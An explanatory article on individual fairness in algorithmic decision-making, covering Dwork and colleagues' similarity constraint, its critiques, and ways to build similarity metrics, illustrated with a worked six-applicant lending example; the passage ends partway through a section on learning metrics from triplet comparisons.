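# Individual Fairness and the Problem of Finding Comparable Pairs

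## What individual fairness asks and how it is checked

Individual fairness requires that people who are similar for a given task receive similar outcomes. The task might be granting loans, admitting students or choosing candidates for interview. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) gave the requirement its standard mathematical form. Earlier work had mostly measured discrimination by comparing groups, such as by checking whether women and men received loans at the same rate. Dwork and colleagues showed that a system can pass that test and still treat particular people badly, and they proposed comparing people two at a time.

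An evaluator who uses individual fairness to check a lending system for sex discrimination needs a woman and a man who are similar in everything relevant to the loan. Real records often contain few such pairs, and people disagree about what is relevant. These two problems cause most of the practical difficulty of individual fairness.

### Classifiers, scores and six loan applicants

A classifier is a rule that uses known facts about a case to guess something unknown. A lender's classifier might use an applicant's income and credit history to guess whether the applicant will repay. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain in the *Classification* chapter of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* that most classifiers use a score, a single number that summarises the evidence, such as the estimated probability of repayment. A threshold then turns the score into a decision. For example, body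 mass index is a simple score, and a doctor who regards everyone above 30 as at risk of diabetes is using it as a rather inaccurate classifier. In machine learning, a program works out the score from past cases with known outcomes, so the score can reproduce patterns in those cases, including unfair ones.

Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, list the common inputs to loan systems, which include credit history, income, employment status, address and the size and purpose of the loan, but also marital status, gender and age. Lenders use the predicted risk of default to approve or refuse a loan and to set its interest rate, so an unfair outcome can be a loan at a rate so high that the borrower is likely to default.

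A hypothetical lender has six applicants. The last column gives the probability that the lender's system approves each application. For example, it would approve someone like A 45 times in 100. Dwork and colleagues likewise allow the outcome to depend partly on chance, and they compare people's probabilities rather than single yes-or-no decisions.

| Applicant | Sex | Income (thousands) | Credit history (years) | Approval probability |
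|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Woman | 40 | 6 | 0.45 |
| B | Woman | 52 | 9 | 0.60 |
| C | Woman | 30 | 1 | 0.20 |
| D | Man | 42 | 6 | 0.55 |
| E | Man | 55 | 10 | 0.63 |
| F | Man | 90 | 15 | 0.92 |

### Sensitive attributes and proxies

A sensitive attribute is a characteristic such as sex or race that should not by itself change a decision. The law partly determines which characteristics count. The prohibited grounds in US credit law include sex, race, colour, national origin, religion, age and marital status, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.

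Deleting the column for sex before building a lending system does not reliably keep sex out of its decisions, because other features can act as proxies. A proxy is a feature that is not itself sensitive but carries information about the sensitive attribute. Researchers call the deletion approach fairness through unawareness, or blindness. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank whose system learns from twenty years of loans that people in one postcode tend to default. The data contain nothing about skin colour, but if the postcode correlates with racial origin, refusing everyone who lives there will harm people of that origin. Human lenders did much the same long before machine learning by denying services to whole neighbourhoods, a practice known as redlining.

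Deleting the postcode as well would not be enough. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) distinguishes single revealing features, such as the name on a résumé, from combinations of features, such as a browsing history. Combinations are harder to deal with. Barocas and colleagues note that visiting the website Pinterest correlated only slightly with being female, too slightly to identify anyone's gender. But a browsing history contains many such correlations, and together they allow a fairly accurate guess. When developers remove the sensitive attribute from data this rich, training tends to recover the same information from the remaining features and produce essentially the same classifier.

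Removing sensitive attributes from a model does not guarantee equal outcome rates across groups. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, studied 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe using models that excluded these attributes. Under the simplest model, the favourable-outcome rate for a marginalised ethnic and socioeconomic subgroup was 0.67 times that of the comparison group. Under a more accurate neural network, the ratio was 0.58. These ratios do not prove that the models used proxies for the excluded attributes, since the groups may also have differed in their ability to repay.

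A lender also cannot delete every proxy, because many proxies are useful. Sharma, who works at the lender Upstart, gives the example of length of credit history in *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026). It helps predict repayment but may also reveal an applicant's age. Sharma proposes testing whether a feature reveals too much by dividing its values into ranges, calculating what share of the people in each range belong to the group in question, and looking at the highest share. An average would miss some proxies. For example, a yes-or-no feature might be "no" for everyone outside a group and "yes" for a few people inside it. The feature reveals little about most people, but it identifies those few with certainty, and a complex model can use that.

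The cut-off for this test has to depend on the group's size. Suppose evaluators flagged a feature only when group members made up 95% of the people in some range of its values. For a group that is half of the population, members would have to be 19 times as likely as non-members to fall in that range. For a group that is 3% of the population, they would have to be about 614 times as likely. Sharma therefore holds this ratio, the strength of evidence, constant and lets the cut-off vary. At a strength of 19, the cut-off for the 3% group falls from 95% to about 37%. Evaluators must still judge whether a flagged feature is acceptable, since practitioners accept credit scores even though they differ clearly between demographic groups.

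Deleting the sensitive attribute can still be worthwhile. Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, compared models with and without the attribute on several datasets and found that leaving it out could narrow the gap between groups with almost no loss of accuracy. For example, a model that assigned unemployed people in a European country to job training would have performed as well without the attribute, and with a smaller gap. But leaving the attribute out can also cause mistakes. Dwork and colleagues imagine a minority whose most talented students go into engineering, while the most talented students elsewhere go into finance. An organisation that looks for talent among economists without knowing this will pick the wrong members of the minority.

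In 2026 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) narrowed the legal significance of proxies in lending when it removed the "effects test", under which a neutral policy could be unlawful because of its unequal results. The new official interpretation, reproduced in NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B*, covers neutral criteria only if they are proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people. On that reading, a postcode rule that a lender adopted in good faith would be lawful under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act whatever its effect by race. Rouzer (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the changes on 29 October.

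### Group averages and pairs of people

Statistical parity means equal rates of a favourable outcome in two groups. For the lender in the table, it would require that

Pr(approval | woman) = Pr(approval | man).

The women's approval probabilities average 0.42 and the men's 0.70, so the system falls well short of equality. Evaluators often relax the equation and accept a ratio somewhat below 1. Barocas and colleagues mention 0.8, which appears in discussions of US discrimination law. The ratio here is about 0.60, which is below that threshold too.

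A group average doesn't show which members of the group did well. Suppose the lender approved only C among the women and only F among the men. Both groups would have an approval rate of one in three, so statistical parity would hold exactly. But the lender would have refused A and B, who both earn more than C and have longer credit histories. Dwork and colleagues describe a firm that does this maliciously, selecting unqualified members of a group so that their poor results will seem to justify future discrimination. According to Barocas and colleagues, something similar can happen without malice when a company has mostly hired from one group and so knows better how to choose among that group's members.

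Individual fairness, by contrast, sets constraints that "bind on specific pairs of individuals" (*The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, 2018). Applicants A and D have equally long credit histories and nearly the same income, but A's chance of approval is 0.45 and D's is 0.55. Under individual fairness, that difference needs an explanation regardless of the group averages.

Comparing pairs can also work when there is too little data to compare groups. Google's *Fairness*, a set of training pages for developers, describes 100 college applicants of whom only six have a recorded demographic group. Six records are too few to assess group rates, but an evaluator can still take two equally qualified candidates, one from each group, and check whether the model makes the same decision about both. (Google calls this "counterfactual fairness", although both candidates are real and the term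 has a different meaning in research on causal models.) Google acknowledges that correcting a handful of pairs may do nothing about a disadvantage that affects a whole group. In the table, the women earn less than the men on average, so a system could treat every close pair alike and still approve fewer women.

Comparisons between individuals sometimes conflict with comparisons between groups. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, imagines an employer who adjusts a hiring model because it favours men. A man who then fails to get an interview complains that women with very similar qualifications got one. Binns argues that such conflicts usually come from unstated assumptions about why the groups differ, not from a clash of principles. For example, someone who believes that discrimination has lowered one group's test scores has a reason to think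 that two applicants from different groups with equal scores are not equally able.

### Like cases and the choice of whom to compare

The idea behind individual fairness is much older than computing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality* (2001) traces it to Aristotle's maxim "treat like cases as like", which appears in the *Nicomachean Ethics* and the *Politics*. Philosophers generally accept the maxim, but it is empty until someone specifies the respects in which two cases have to be alike, because any two people are alike in some ways and different in others. Binns makes the same point about sensitive attributes. A woman and a man can count as similar only if we leave their sex out of the comparison, and consistency alone does not explain why we should leave out sex and keep income. Justifying that choice requires a view about which differences between people may fairly affect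 what they receive.

*Non-Comparative Fairness for Human-Auditing and Its Relation to Traditional Fairness Notions* (2021) divides the maxim into two rules, that similar cases must receive similar treatment and that dissimilar cases must receive different treatment. Individual fairness adopts only the first. A lender that gave all six applicants a probability of 0.50 would satisfy it, even though F has three times C's income and fifteen times the credit history.

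An evaluator has to decide whom to compare before checking anything, which *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026) describes as a recurring challenge for the field. One option is to ask people. In the studies behind *Elicited Adaptation* (2026), respondents saw pairs of criminal defendants and judged whether each pair was "similarly situated", meaning comparable enough that significantly different risk scores would be unfair. For pairs already classed as similar, respondents then judged whether a particular difference in scores was acceptable. People who agree that two defendants are similar may still disagree about how large a difference to tolerate.

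Dwork and colleagues express likeness as a number. A similarity metric is a function that gives the distance between two people for one task, where 0 means that the system should treat them the same. For the six loan applicants, let the distance be

distance = income gap / 100 + credit history gap / 20, with a maximum of 1.

Income is in thousands and credit history is in years, so a gap of 10,000 in income counts as much as a gap of two years in credit history. The formula does not use sex. A and D differ by 2,000 in income and have the same length of credit history, so the distance between them is 2/100 + 0/20 = 0.02. Their chances of approval differ by 0.10, and whether that is too much for a distance of 0.02 depends on the exact constraint that Dwork and colleagues impose.

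Evaluators can obtain pairs in three ways. They can search the data for a matched pair, two real people from different groups who are close under the metric, such as A and D. They can change only the sensitive attribute in a single record, for example by resubmitting A's application as a man's. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) treats this comparison as a refinement of individual fairness. Evaluators can also use a causal model, a set of assumptions about which characteristics influence which others, to rebuild A's record with the income and credit history that A might have had as a man.

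## The similarity constraint of Dwork and colleagues

Dwork and colleagues wrote individual fairness as an inequality that has to hold for every two people. They start with a set of people, V, and a set of possible outcomes, A, such as approval and refusal. A classifier M gives each person x a probability for each outcome, and Mx stands for that list of probabilities. The similarity metric d gives the distance between two people, and a second measure, D, gives the distance between two lists of probabilities. The classifier is individually fair if

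D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y) for every x and y in V.

This is the Lipschitz condition, under which two people's outcomes may differ by no more than the distance between them. (The A and D in this notation are unrelated to applicants A and D in the loan example.)

The simplest choice for D is the total variation distance, which adds up the differences between two people's probabilities and halves the total:

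D_tv(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|, summed over all outcomes a.

Applicant A has a 0.45 chance of approval and a 0.55 chance of refusal, while applicant D has a 0.55 chance of approval and a 0.45 chance of refusal. Both probabilities differ by 0.10, so the distance is 0.10. With only two outcomes, the distance always equals the difference in approval probability.

The six applicants form 15 pairs. Each cell below gives the difference in approval probability, followed by the distance under the similarity metric.

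| | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15 / 0.27 | 0.25 / 0.35 | **0.10 / 0.02** | 0.18 / 0.35 | 0.47 / 0.95 |
| B | | 0.40 / 0.62 | 0.05 / 0.25 | 0.03 / 0.08 | 0.32 / 0.68 |
| C | | | 0.35 / 0.37 | 0.43 / 0.70 | 0.72 / 1.00 |
| D | | | | 0.08 / 0.33 | 0.37 / 0.93 |
| E | | | | | 0.29 / 0.60 |

Only the pair A and D breaks the condition. The lender could fix this by raising A's probability to 0.53 or lowering D's to 0.47, and the other 14 pairs would still comply. The condition gives no reason to prefer one repair to the other.

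Dwork and colleagues suggest that another choice for D, the relative ℓ∞ metric, may work better. It is the logarithm of the largest ratio between the two people's probabilities for any outcome, dividing the larger probability by the smaller. Differential privacy, a standard for releasing statistics without exposing anyone's data, uses the same measure and, as they show, is a special case of their condition. The choice of D matters most for rare outcomes. If one person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a loan and another has 20 in 1,000, the total variation distance is only 0.019, but the ratio is 20 and its natural logarithm is about 3. Anyone who changes D therefore has to rescale d. If the lender switched to the ratio measure and kept its distances, 12 of the 15 pairs would break the condition.

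### Why the outcomes are random

With fixed yes-or-no decisions, the lender would have to approve all six applicants or refuse them all. The total variation distance between certain approval and certain refusal is 1, so two people may receive different decisions only if they are at least 1 apart. Only C and F are that far apart, but A is less than 1 from each of the other five applicants, so they would all have to receive the same decision as A. If the lender instead assigns probabilities of approval, the treatment can change gradually between C and F.

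For the same reason, the condition conflicts with sharp cut-offs. *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (Fleisher, 2021) cites an argument by Johnson and Jordan that a very similar legal rule would forbid a minimum driving age, because a minimum age treats people born a day apart differently.

Räz (2023) points out in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* that adding a cut-off to a score that complies with the constraint can also produce decisions that violate it. Suppose the lender gave A a score of 0.49 and D a score of 0.51, and all 15 pairs complied. If it then approved everyone above 0.50, it would be certain to refuse A and approve D. Dwork and colleagues prove that further processing is harmless when it acts on an outcome already drawn at random, but their proof does not cover cut-offs, which act on the probabilities. Most lenders use cut-offs, so an evaluator who checks only their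 scores may miss unfair decisions.

### Letting the decision-maker choose within the limits

Many classifiers can satisfy the condition for a given metric, and Dwork and colleagues let the decision-maker pick the one it likes best. A loss function L(x, a) states what it costs the decision-maker to give outcome a to person x. The task is then to

- minimise the average over all people x of Σ Mx(a) L(x, a),
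- while keeping D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair,
- and making each person's probabilities non-negative with a sum of 1.

With either choice of D, this is a linear program, meaning the goal and all the limits are linear in the probabilities. Computers solve linear programs efficiently, but the number of pairs grows quickly, and 10,000 applicants form about 50 million.

Suppose the lender expects to lose 1,000 on a loan to A and 3,000 on a loan to C. It expects to gain 1,000 on each loan to B, D or E, and 3,000 on a loan to F. Without the condition, it would refuse A and C, approve the others and expect a profit of 6,000. Under the condition, its best choice is as follows.

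| Applicant | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval probability | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.70 | 1 |

The expected profit falls to 4,340. The lender believes that D is a good risk and A is a bad one, but the metric places them only 0.02 apart, so their probabilities of getting a loan can differ by at most 0.02.

Dwork and colleagues did not want to trust the decision-maker, so they did not let it choose the metric. They expected a regulator to impose the metric or a civil rights organisation to propose one, and they wanted it to be public and open to revision. Obtaining such a metric is a separate and harder problem. In their main example, an advertising network sorts web users into 66 market segments, and a credit card company uses the segments to decide which card to show each user. The network would hold the data and enforce the condition, while the company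 would express its preferences only through the loss function.

Later researchers have often relaxed the requirement that every pair must comply. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* argues that a few difficult pairs can force large changes to a whole system and reduce its accuracy unnecessarily. One remedy is to apply the condition only to pairs within a certain radius. The paper goes further and compares each person's score with the average score of their neighbours, giving closer neighbours more weight. With a radius of 0.30 and equal weights, A's neighbours are B and D, whose scores average 0.575, so A is 0.125 below them. D is only 0.025 above the average of its neighbours, A and B. The method identifies A's score as out of line, which a list of failing pairs cannot do. But D's gap is small partly because A scores lower than D and B scores higher, so the two differences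 offset each other. A small gap for each person therefore does not guarantee that every pair complies.

### The largest possible gap between groups

Dwork and colleagues used the earthmover distance to work out how large a gap between two groups' approval rates the Lipschitz condition allows. This distance is the least total movement needed to make one group's distribution match the other's, where each move counts as the share of the group moved multiplied by how far it moves. For two groups of equal size, it is the average distance between paired members in the one-to-one pairing that makes this average smallest.

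There are six ways to pair the three women with the three men. Pairing A with D, B with E, and C with F gives the smallest total distance, 0.02 + 0.08 + 1.00 = 1.10. The earthmover distance is 1.10/3, or about 0.37.

The gap between the men's and the women's mean scores equals the average of the score differences within the three pairs. The Lipschitz condition limits each of those differences to the distance between the two people, so the gap in a compliant system cannot exceed 0.37. This argument works for any pairing, and the pairing with the smallest average distance gives the tightest limit.

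Dwork and colleagues also prove that, under total variation, some compliant classifier produces a gap as large as the earthmover distance, provided that no distance exceeds 1 and that d is a true metric, in which the distance between two people is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. The lender's most profitable choice reaches this limit here, with a mean of 0.32 for the women and 0.69 for the men. For the relative ℓ∞ metric, they prove only that the gap cannot exceed the earthmover distance, and they leave the exact limit open.

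An evaluator can use the theorem to detect violations of the condition but not to rule them out. A gap above 0.37 would prove that at least one pair breaks the condition, even if nobody had found the pair. The lender's original scores had a gap of only 0.28, but the scores for A and D still differed too much.

Under the theorem, the Lipschitz condition brings a system close to statistical parity only if the metric places the two groups close together. A regulator who decides that income is relevant to a loan therefore also decides how much inequality between women and men the lender may produce.

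### A minority far from the majority

Dwork and colleagues illustrate the problem with a minority that makes up 10% of the population. Suppose the metric divides 1,000 people into two clusters, roughly by credit score. People within a cluster are almost identical under the metric, and people in different clusters are very far apart.

| | Lower cluster | Higher cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Minority | 90 | 10 |
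| Majority | 90 | 810 |

A lender advertises a good loan to the higher cluster and a worse loan to the lower one. If the clusters are at distance 1, this satisfies the Lipschitz condition, yet 90% of the majority see the better offer, compared with 10% of the minority. The condition places almost no limit on how differently the two groups are treated, because most of the minority are far from most of the majority.

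The lender might defend this by saying that people more likely to repay deserve better terms. But a hostile lender could replace the worse offer with an insulting message that drives away 90% of the minority and only 10% of the majority, and still comply with the constraint.

Requiring statistical parity as well does not solve the problem. Let p be the chance of seeing the better offer in the lower cluster and q the chance in the higher one. The minority's average chance is 0.9p + 0.1q and the majority's is 0.1p + 0.9q. These are equal only if p = q, so the lender would have to treat all 1,000 people alike and ignore credit scores.

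### Fair affirmative action

As a remedy, Dwork and colleagues propose requiring statistical parity, keeping the Lipschitz condition within each group and relaxing it between groups. They call this fair affirmative action. One reason to relax the condition between groups is that distances between members of different groups may be less reliable than distances within a group.

The method has two steps. The first assigns each minority member a mixture of majority members. The mixtures must together cover the majority evenly, similar minority members must receive similar mixtures, and the total distance must be as small as possible. The second step solves the linear program for the majority alone, with a loss function that also counts the effects on the minority. Each minority member then receives the average treatment of the people in their mixture. In the loan example, the lender could not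 give each woman the treatment of one man, because A and B are 0.27 apart and assigning them to two different men with certainty would treat them as if they had nothing in common.

In the two-cluster case, the 90 minority members in the lower cluster must all receive nearly the same mixture. To cover the majority evenly, about 89% of that mixture must come from the higher cluster. If the lender keeps showing the majority the same advertisements, these 90 people will see the better offer about 89% of the time. Their 90 majority neighbours, who have similar credit scores, will never see it. Both groups see the better offer at the same overall rate, 90%, but the majority's poorest credit risks have a strong complaint under individual fairness, much like the man in Binns's hiring example who lost an interview to similarly qualified women.

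Dwork and colleagues also mention changing the metric until the two groups are close together. This suits people who think the original metric misses potential that unequal access to resources has left undeveloped. On that view, the strongest members of the minority resemble the strongest members of the majority, whatever their recorded scores. The neighbours' complaint then disappears, because the new metric no longer classes them as similar to the minority members who did better, but the disagreement is now about which metric to use.

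### Systems that comply and still seem unfair

Fleisher objects that a system can always satisfy the similarity constraint by treating everyone identically. One of his examples is a college admissions system that rejects every applicant, including those who would do well. Another is a tool for predicting reoffending whose designers start with fair scores and then raise everyone's score by the same large amount for no reason. Both systems treat similar people similarly, so Fleisher concludes that similar treatment is at best necessary for fairness.

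One reply is that these systems commit a different kind of wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes Joel Feinberg's distinction between comparative justice, where what people are due depends on how others are treated, and non-comparative justice, where it does not. Some scholars reserve the word "fairness" for the comparative kind. On this view, an applicant whom the college rejects along with everyone else has a non-comparative complaint, which individual fairness was never meant to cover. Fleisher answers that the applicant could naturally call the rejection unfair. He adds that if defenders narrow the word, individual fairness becomes less useful for making automated decisions ethical. His second point seems stronger because it does not depend on how people use the word.

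Räz offers two further replies. Rejecting everyone need not be discrimination, because it puts no group at a relative disadvantage, and it is also very harmful to an organisation that needs to accept some people. In the linear program, a lender that refused all six applicants would earn nothing, compared with 4,340 under its best compliant policy. But this harm discourages blanket rejection only when the decision-maker suffers from its own mistakes. A lender loses money when it turns away good customers, whereas an agency that rates everyone as dangerous may suffer little from detaining harmless people.

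Fleisher also argues that for some tasks no accurate metric can exist. He describes an admissions committee that cannot choose between Bridget, who has volunteered for charity, and Claire, who has won science competitions. Claire then raises her test score by 20 points, and the committee still cannot choose. If being undecided means that the two are equally far from an ideal student, then Claire's distance from the ideal equals Bridget's both before and after the improvement, so it has not changed. But the higher score brought Claire closer to the ideal, which is a contradiction.

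Defenders can answer that a similarity metric does not have to rank people. Dwork and colleagues remark that a metric built from several attributes does not obviously measure quality. The committee could, without contradiction, place Bridget 0.05 away from both versions of Claire and place the two versions 0.01 apart. Part of the objection remains, because the committee has no principled way to choose 0.05 over 0.15.

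### Gerrymandering a compliant system

Räz shows that a compliant system can also harm particular groups and people. He calls it "gerrymandering" to change a system so that one measure of fairness still holds while another gets worse. This is possible because the Lipschitz condition limits how far apart two scores may be but doesn't stop them from moving closer together or changing places.

One of his methods resembles folding a strip of paper marked with the scores, which reverses the order of some marks but never moves any two further apart. Suppose the lender starts with the scores that comply (0.49 for A, 0.51 for D and the original scores for the others), folds the strip at 0.20 and 0.49, and then shifts all the scores so that the lowest is 0.

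| Applicant | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before folding | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| After folding | 0 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.43 |

All 15 pairs still comply. Yet C, who has the lowest income and the shortest credit history, now has a better chance than anyone except F. This is a weaker version of a scheme that Dwork and colleagues said their condition would prevent, in which a firm deliberately selects the least qualified members of a group.

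The condition does limit the damage. C's advantage over A can never exceed 0.35, the distance between them. Without the condition, a lender could approve C and refuse A. Folding also reduces the lender's expected profit to 690, which would deter most lenders, but perhaps not one that wanted to build a case against lending to women.

Someone could easily use Räz's other main method by accident. It sets all the scores in a range, say from 0.4 to 0.5, to 0.4 and lowers every higher score by 0.1. Suppose that half of one group and a fifth of another have scores in this range, averaging 0.45, and that a tenth of each group scores higher. The first group's mean falls by 0.035 and the second group's by 0.020. The order of the scores stays the same apart from new ties, so checking the order would not reveal the problem. Räz notes that something like this can happen when a developer sorts scores into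 risk bands. The method harms one group more than another only if their scores are distributed differently, which is common.

He recommends combining individual fairness with group measures and, in some settings, also requiring systems to preserve the order of the scores. The two examples suggest that both additions are needed. A check of group averages would catch the compressed scores but miss the folded ones, because folding reduces the gap between women and men from 0.28 in the lender's original system to 0.06. Stewart (2024) makes a related point in *The Ideals Program in Algorithmic Fairness*. If "alike" means having the same actual outcome, a system could treat like cases alike perfectly while giving everyone who will repay a lower score than everyone who will not.

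An unsuitable metric can also make the condition trivial to satisfy. In one of Räz's examples, the data distinguish every person from every other and the metric puts any two different people at distance 1, so every classifier complies. A metric that sets all distances to 0 instead forces the system to treat everyone identically. Dwork and colleagues would reply that a metric should express a public judgement about who is similar, and that neither of these does. Räz agrees that making such judgements explicit is useful, but he sees no reason why they must be expressed as distances.

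### Base rate tracking

Eva (2024) argues in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* that nobody has a principled way to set the distances between individuals, and that evaluators should compare groups instead. If a second algorithm chooses which features make people similar, someone has to ensure that this algorithm is fair, and using the Lipschitz condition to do so would require another metric. Equally accurate models also often rely on different features and so imply different metrics.

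Groups, by contrast, have base rates, meaning the share of a group's members with the characteristic that the system predicts, such as repaying a loan. Eva's criterion, base rate tracking, requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. If the six approval probabilities were predictions of repayment, and 60% of such women and 80% of such men repaid, the base rates would differ by 0.20 and the average scores by 0.28, so the system would exaggerate the difference. It would also fail the version based on ratios, which Eva allows, because the women's average score is 0.60 times the men's and their base rate would be 0.75 times the men's. Stewart argues that the version based on differences may be the better one, because of what each version would require if it held for every possible division of the population into groups.

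Base rate tracking has a weakness that the Lipschitz condition does not. If the lender exchanged the scores of B and C, the women's average would remain 0.42 and the result of Eva's test would not change. But the scores of B and E would then differ by 0.43 at a distance of only 0.08, which breaches the Lipschitz condition. Eva concedes that base rate tracking alone would miss such an exchange, but replies that the Lipschitz condition detects it only if someone has already found a suitable metric, and that other group measures would detect the practice on a large scale. These include equal false positive rates, equal false negative rates and calibration, which requires, for example, that in each group 70% of the people given a score of 70% have the predicted characteristic.

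*An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) proves that, outside trivial cases, no system can track base rates and also have equal rates of both kinds of error across groups. Eva can still endorse calibration, because the paper also shows that it is a stricter requirement than base rate tracking, so every calibrated system tracks base rates.

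Base rate tracking faces two other objections. It requires scores to differ by at least as much as base rates do, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether fairness always demands this. Airports scan everyone's bags even though some passengers pose more risk than others, and many people consider this fair. The second objection is that base rates can reflect past discrimination. Eva answers that the Lipschitz condition does no better, since a metric built from whatever predicts repayment will reflect the same discrimination. That is true of a metric that an algorithm derives from the data, but a regulator could adjust the metric that Dwork and colleagues had in mind to correct for past discrimination.

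## Where the similarity metric comes from

Judging whether two people are similar requires choosing which features to compare, how much weight to give each, and how large a gap counts as a long distance. The loan formula builds in all three choices without justification.

### Features, weights and scale

A and D are the closest pair whatever weights income and credit history receive, because no other pair has a smaller gap in either feature. But the formula gives every other feature a weight of zero, and lenders also consider the size of the loan. Suppose A asked for 10,000, B for 12,000, C for 5,000, D for 25,000, E for 13,000 and F for 20,000, and the metric now adds the gap in loan size (in thousands) divided by 50.

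| Pair | Difference in approval probability | Original distance | Distance with loan size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| B and E | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| A and B | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.31 |

B and E are now the closest pair, and all 15 pairs satisfy the Lipschitz condition, although the lender has not changed any scores. With the new feature, the condition allows A's lower chance of approval even though A asked for the smaller loan, which should make approval easier. The distance doesn't record which applicant a difference favours, so a difference that favours an applicant also permits a worse outcome for that applicant. Adding a feature to a formula like this one can increase distances but never reduce them, so a lender that wants to pass the test has a reason to propose as many features as possible.

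The scale of the distances can change the result even when the order of the pairs stays the same. If the evaluator halved every distance in the original formula, 8 of the 15 pairs would break the condition instead of one. If the evaluator multiplied every distance by five, A and D would be 0.10 apart and the lender would pass.

Dwork and colleagues write that "one of the most challenging aspects" of their framework is justifying the assumption that a metric is available. Ideally, the metric would capture who is truly similar, but they expect that in practice it will be society's best current approximation. They think machine learning could partly automate the distances between members of the same group, while distances between members of different groups may require human insight and knowledge of the field. This makes testing for sex discrimination harder, because it depends most on the distances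 between women and men.

One of their suggestions is to build a metric for the majority first and then have people place each minority member where the most similar majority member is. For example, an expert who decided that B most resembles E would give B all of E's distances, so B would be 0.33 from D instead of 0.25. The expert would make three such placements instead of estimating nine distances between women and men.

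### Existing scores and expert rules

Many organisations already use something like a metric. Dwork and colleagues mention credit scores and the combinations of grades and test results that colleges use. They also mention a cardiology project that searches heart scans, test results and doctors' reports for patients similar to a given patient, although it did not yet produce the distances that their method needs.

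The simplest way to turn a credit score into a metric is to use the gap between two people's scores as their distance. This is easy to do and hard for a lender to manipulate, but two people with the same score are at distance 0 even if they earned it in different ways. The test can also become circular, because a lender whose approval probability rises gradually with the credit score will pass a test that uses the same score as its metric, even if the scores for one group are too low. An institution can adjust the scores first, as some colleges do when they add points to the test results of disadvantaged students, but it then has to defend the size of the adjustment.

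An expert can instead write a rule, such as the loan formula. In *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations*, Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019) doubt that experts can do this well. They give the example of a recruiter who knows that successful researchers in programming languages tend to have fewer citations than those in machine learning. The recruiter can recognise equally strong candidates from the two fields but would struggle to write a formula that gives the right distance for every pair.

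### Euclidean distance on standardised features

When nobody supplies a rule, an evaluator can divide each feature by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely its values spread, and then combine the gaps as if measuring a straight line:

d(x, y) = √ Σ ((xᵢ − yᵢ) / sᵢ)², summed over all features i,

where sᵢ is the standard deviation of feature i. The result looks neutral because nobody has chosen any weights. In fact, the formula assumes that one standard deviation of any feature matters as much as one standard deviation of any other, so that an irrelevant feature counts as much as income.

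Dividing each feature by its standard deviation also makes the weights depend on the other people in the data. Among the six applicants, the standard deviations are about 19,100 for income and 4.3 years for credit history, so 10,000 of income counts as much as 2.3 years of credit history. Without F, the applicant with the highest income, it would count as much as 3.5 years. The distance between A and D would then rise from 0.10 to 0.22, even though their own incomes and credit histories were the same.

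The formula also assumes that a gap of 10,000 matters as much between two poor applicants as between two rich ones, and that every column contains separate information. If the data include both annual and monthly income, the formula counts income twice. Proxies affect the distances too. For example, converting postcodes into numbers would increase the distance between people from different neighbourhoods.

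Human judgments of similarity can differ from the default of Euclidean distance. In one experiment, Lahoti and colleagues trained a model to predict which US communities were violent and to treat communities alike if their residents had rated their safety similarly. The model's predictions became more consistent across communities with similar ratings, but less consistent across communities that were close in Euclidean distance.

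### The Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance is more flexible because it has adjustable weights and lets features interact:

d(x, y) = √((x − y)ᵀ K (x − y)).

Here x − y is the list of gaps between two people and K is a square table of weights. K must be positive semi-definite, which means that the expression under the root is never negative. With two features and gaps u and v, the distance is

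√(K₁₁u² + 2K₁₂uv + K₂₂v²).

K₁₁ and K₂₂ weight the two features, and K₁₂ controls how the features combine. Suppose u is the income gap in units of 10,000 and v is the credit history gap in units of two years. If one applicant earns 10,000 more than another but has two years less history, then u = 1 and v = −1. When K₁₁ and K₂₂ are 1 and K₁₂ is 0, the distance is √2, or about 1.41. If K₁₂ is also 1, the distance is 0 because the extra income fully makes up for the shorter history, a trade-off that separate weights for income and history cannot express.

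In the second case, the distance depends only on the sum of u and v. A table K whose distances depend on only a few such combinations of characteristics has low rank and is easier to learn because it contains fewer independent numbers.

### Learning the weights from triplet questions

*Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (Olson, Deng and colleagues, 2026) proposes learning K from questions of the form "is person i more similar to person j or to person k?" Experts may find these triplet questions easier than estimating a distance. An earlier method by Christina Ilvento also used them, but it needed some numerical distances and assumed that experts never made mistakes.

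Olson and colleagues allow for mistakes by using the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of choices between two options. It gives the probability that an expert picks j as

1 / (1 + exp(d(i, j)² − d(i, k)²)).

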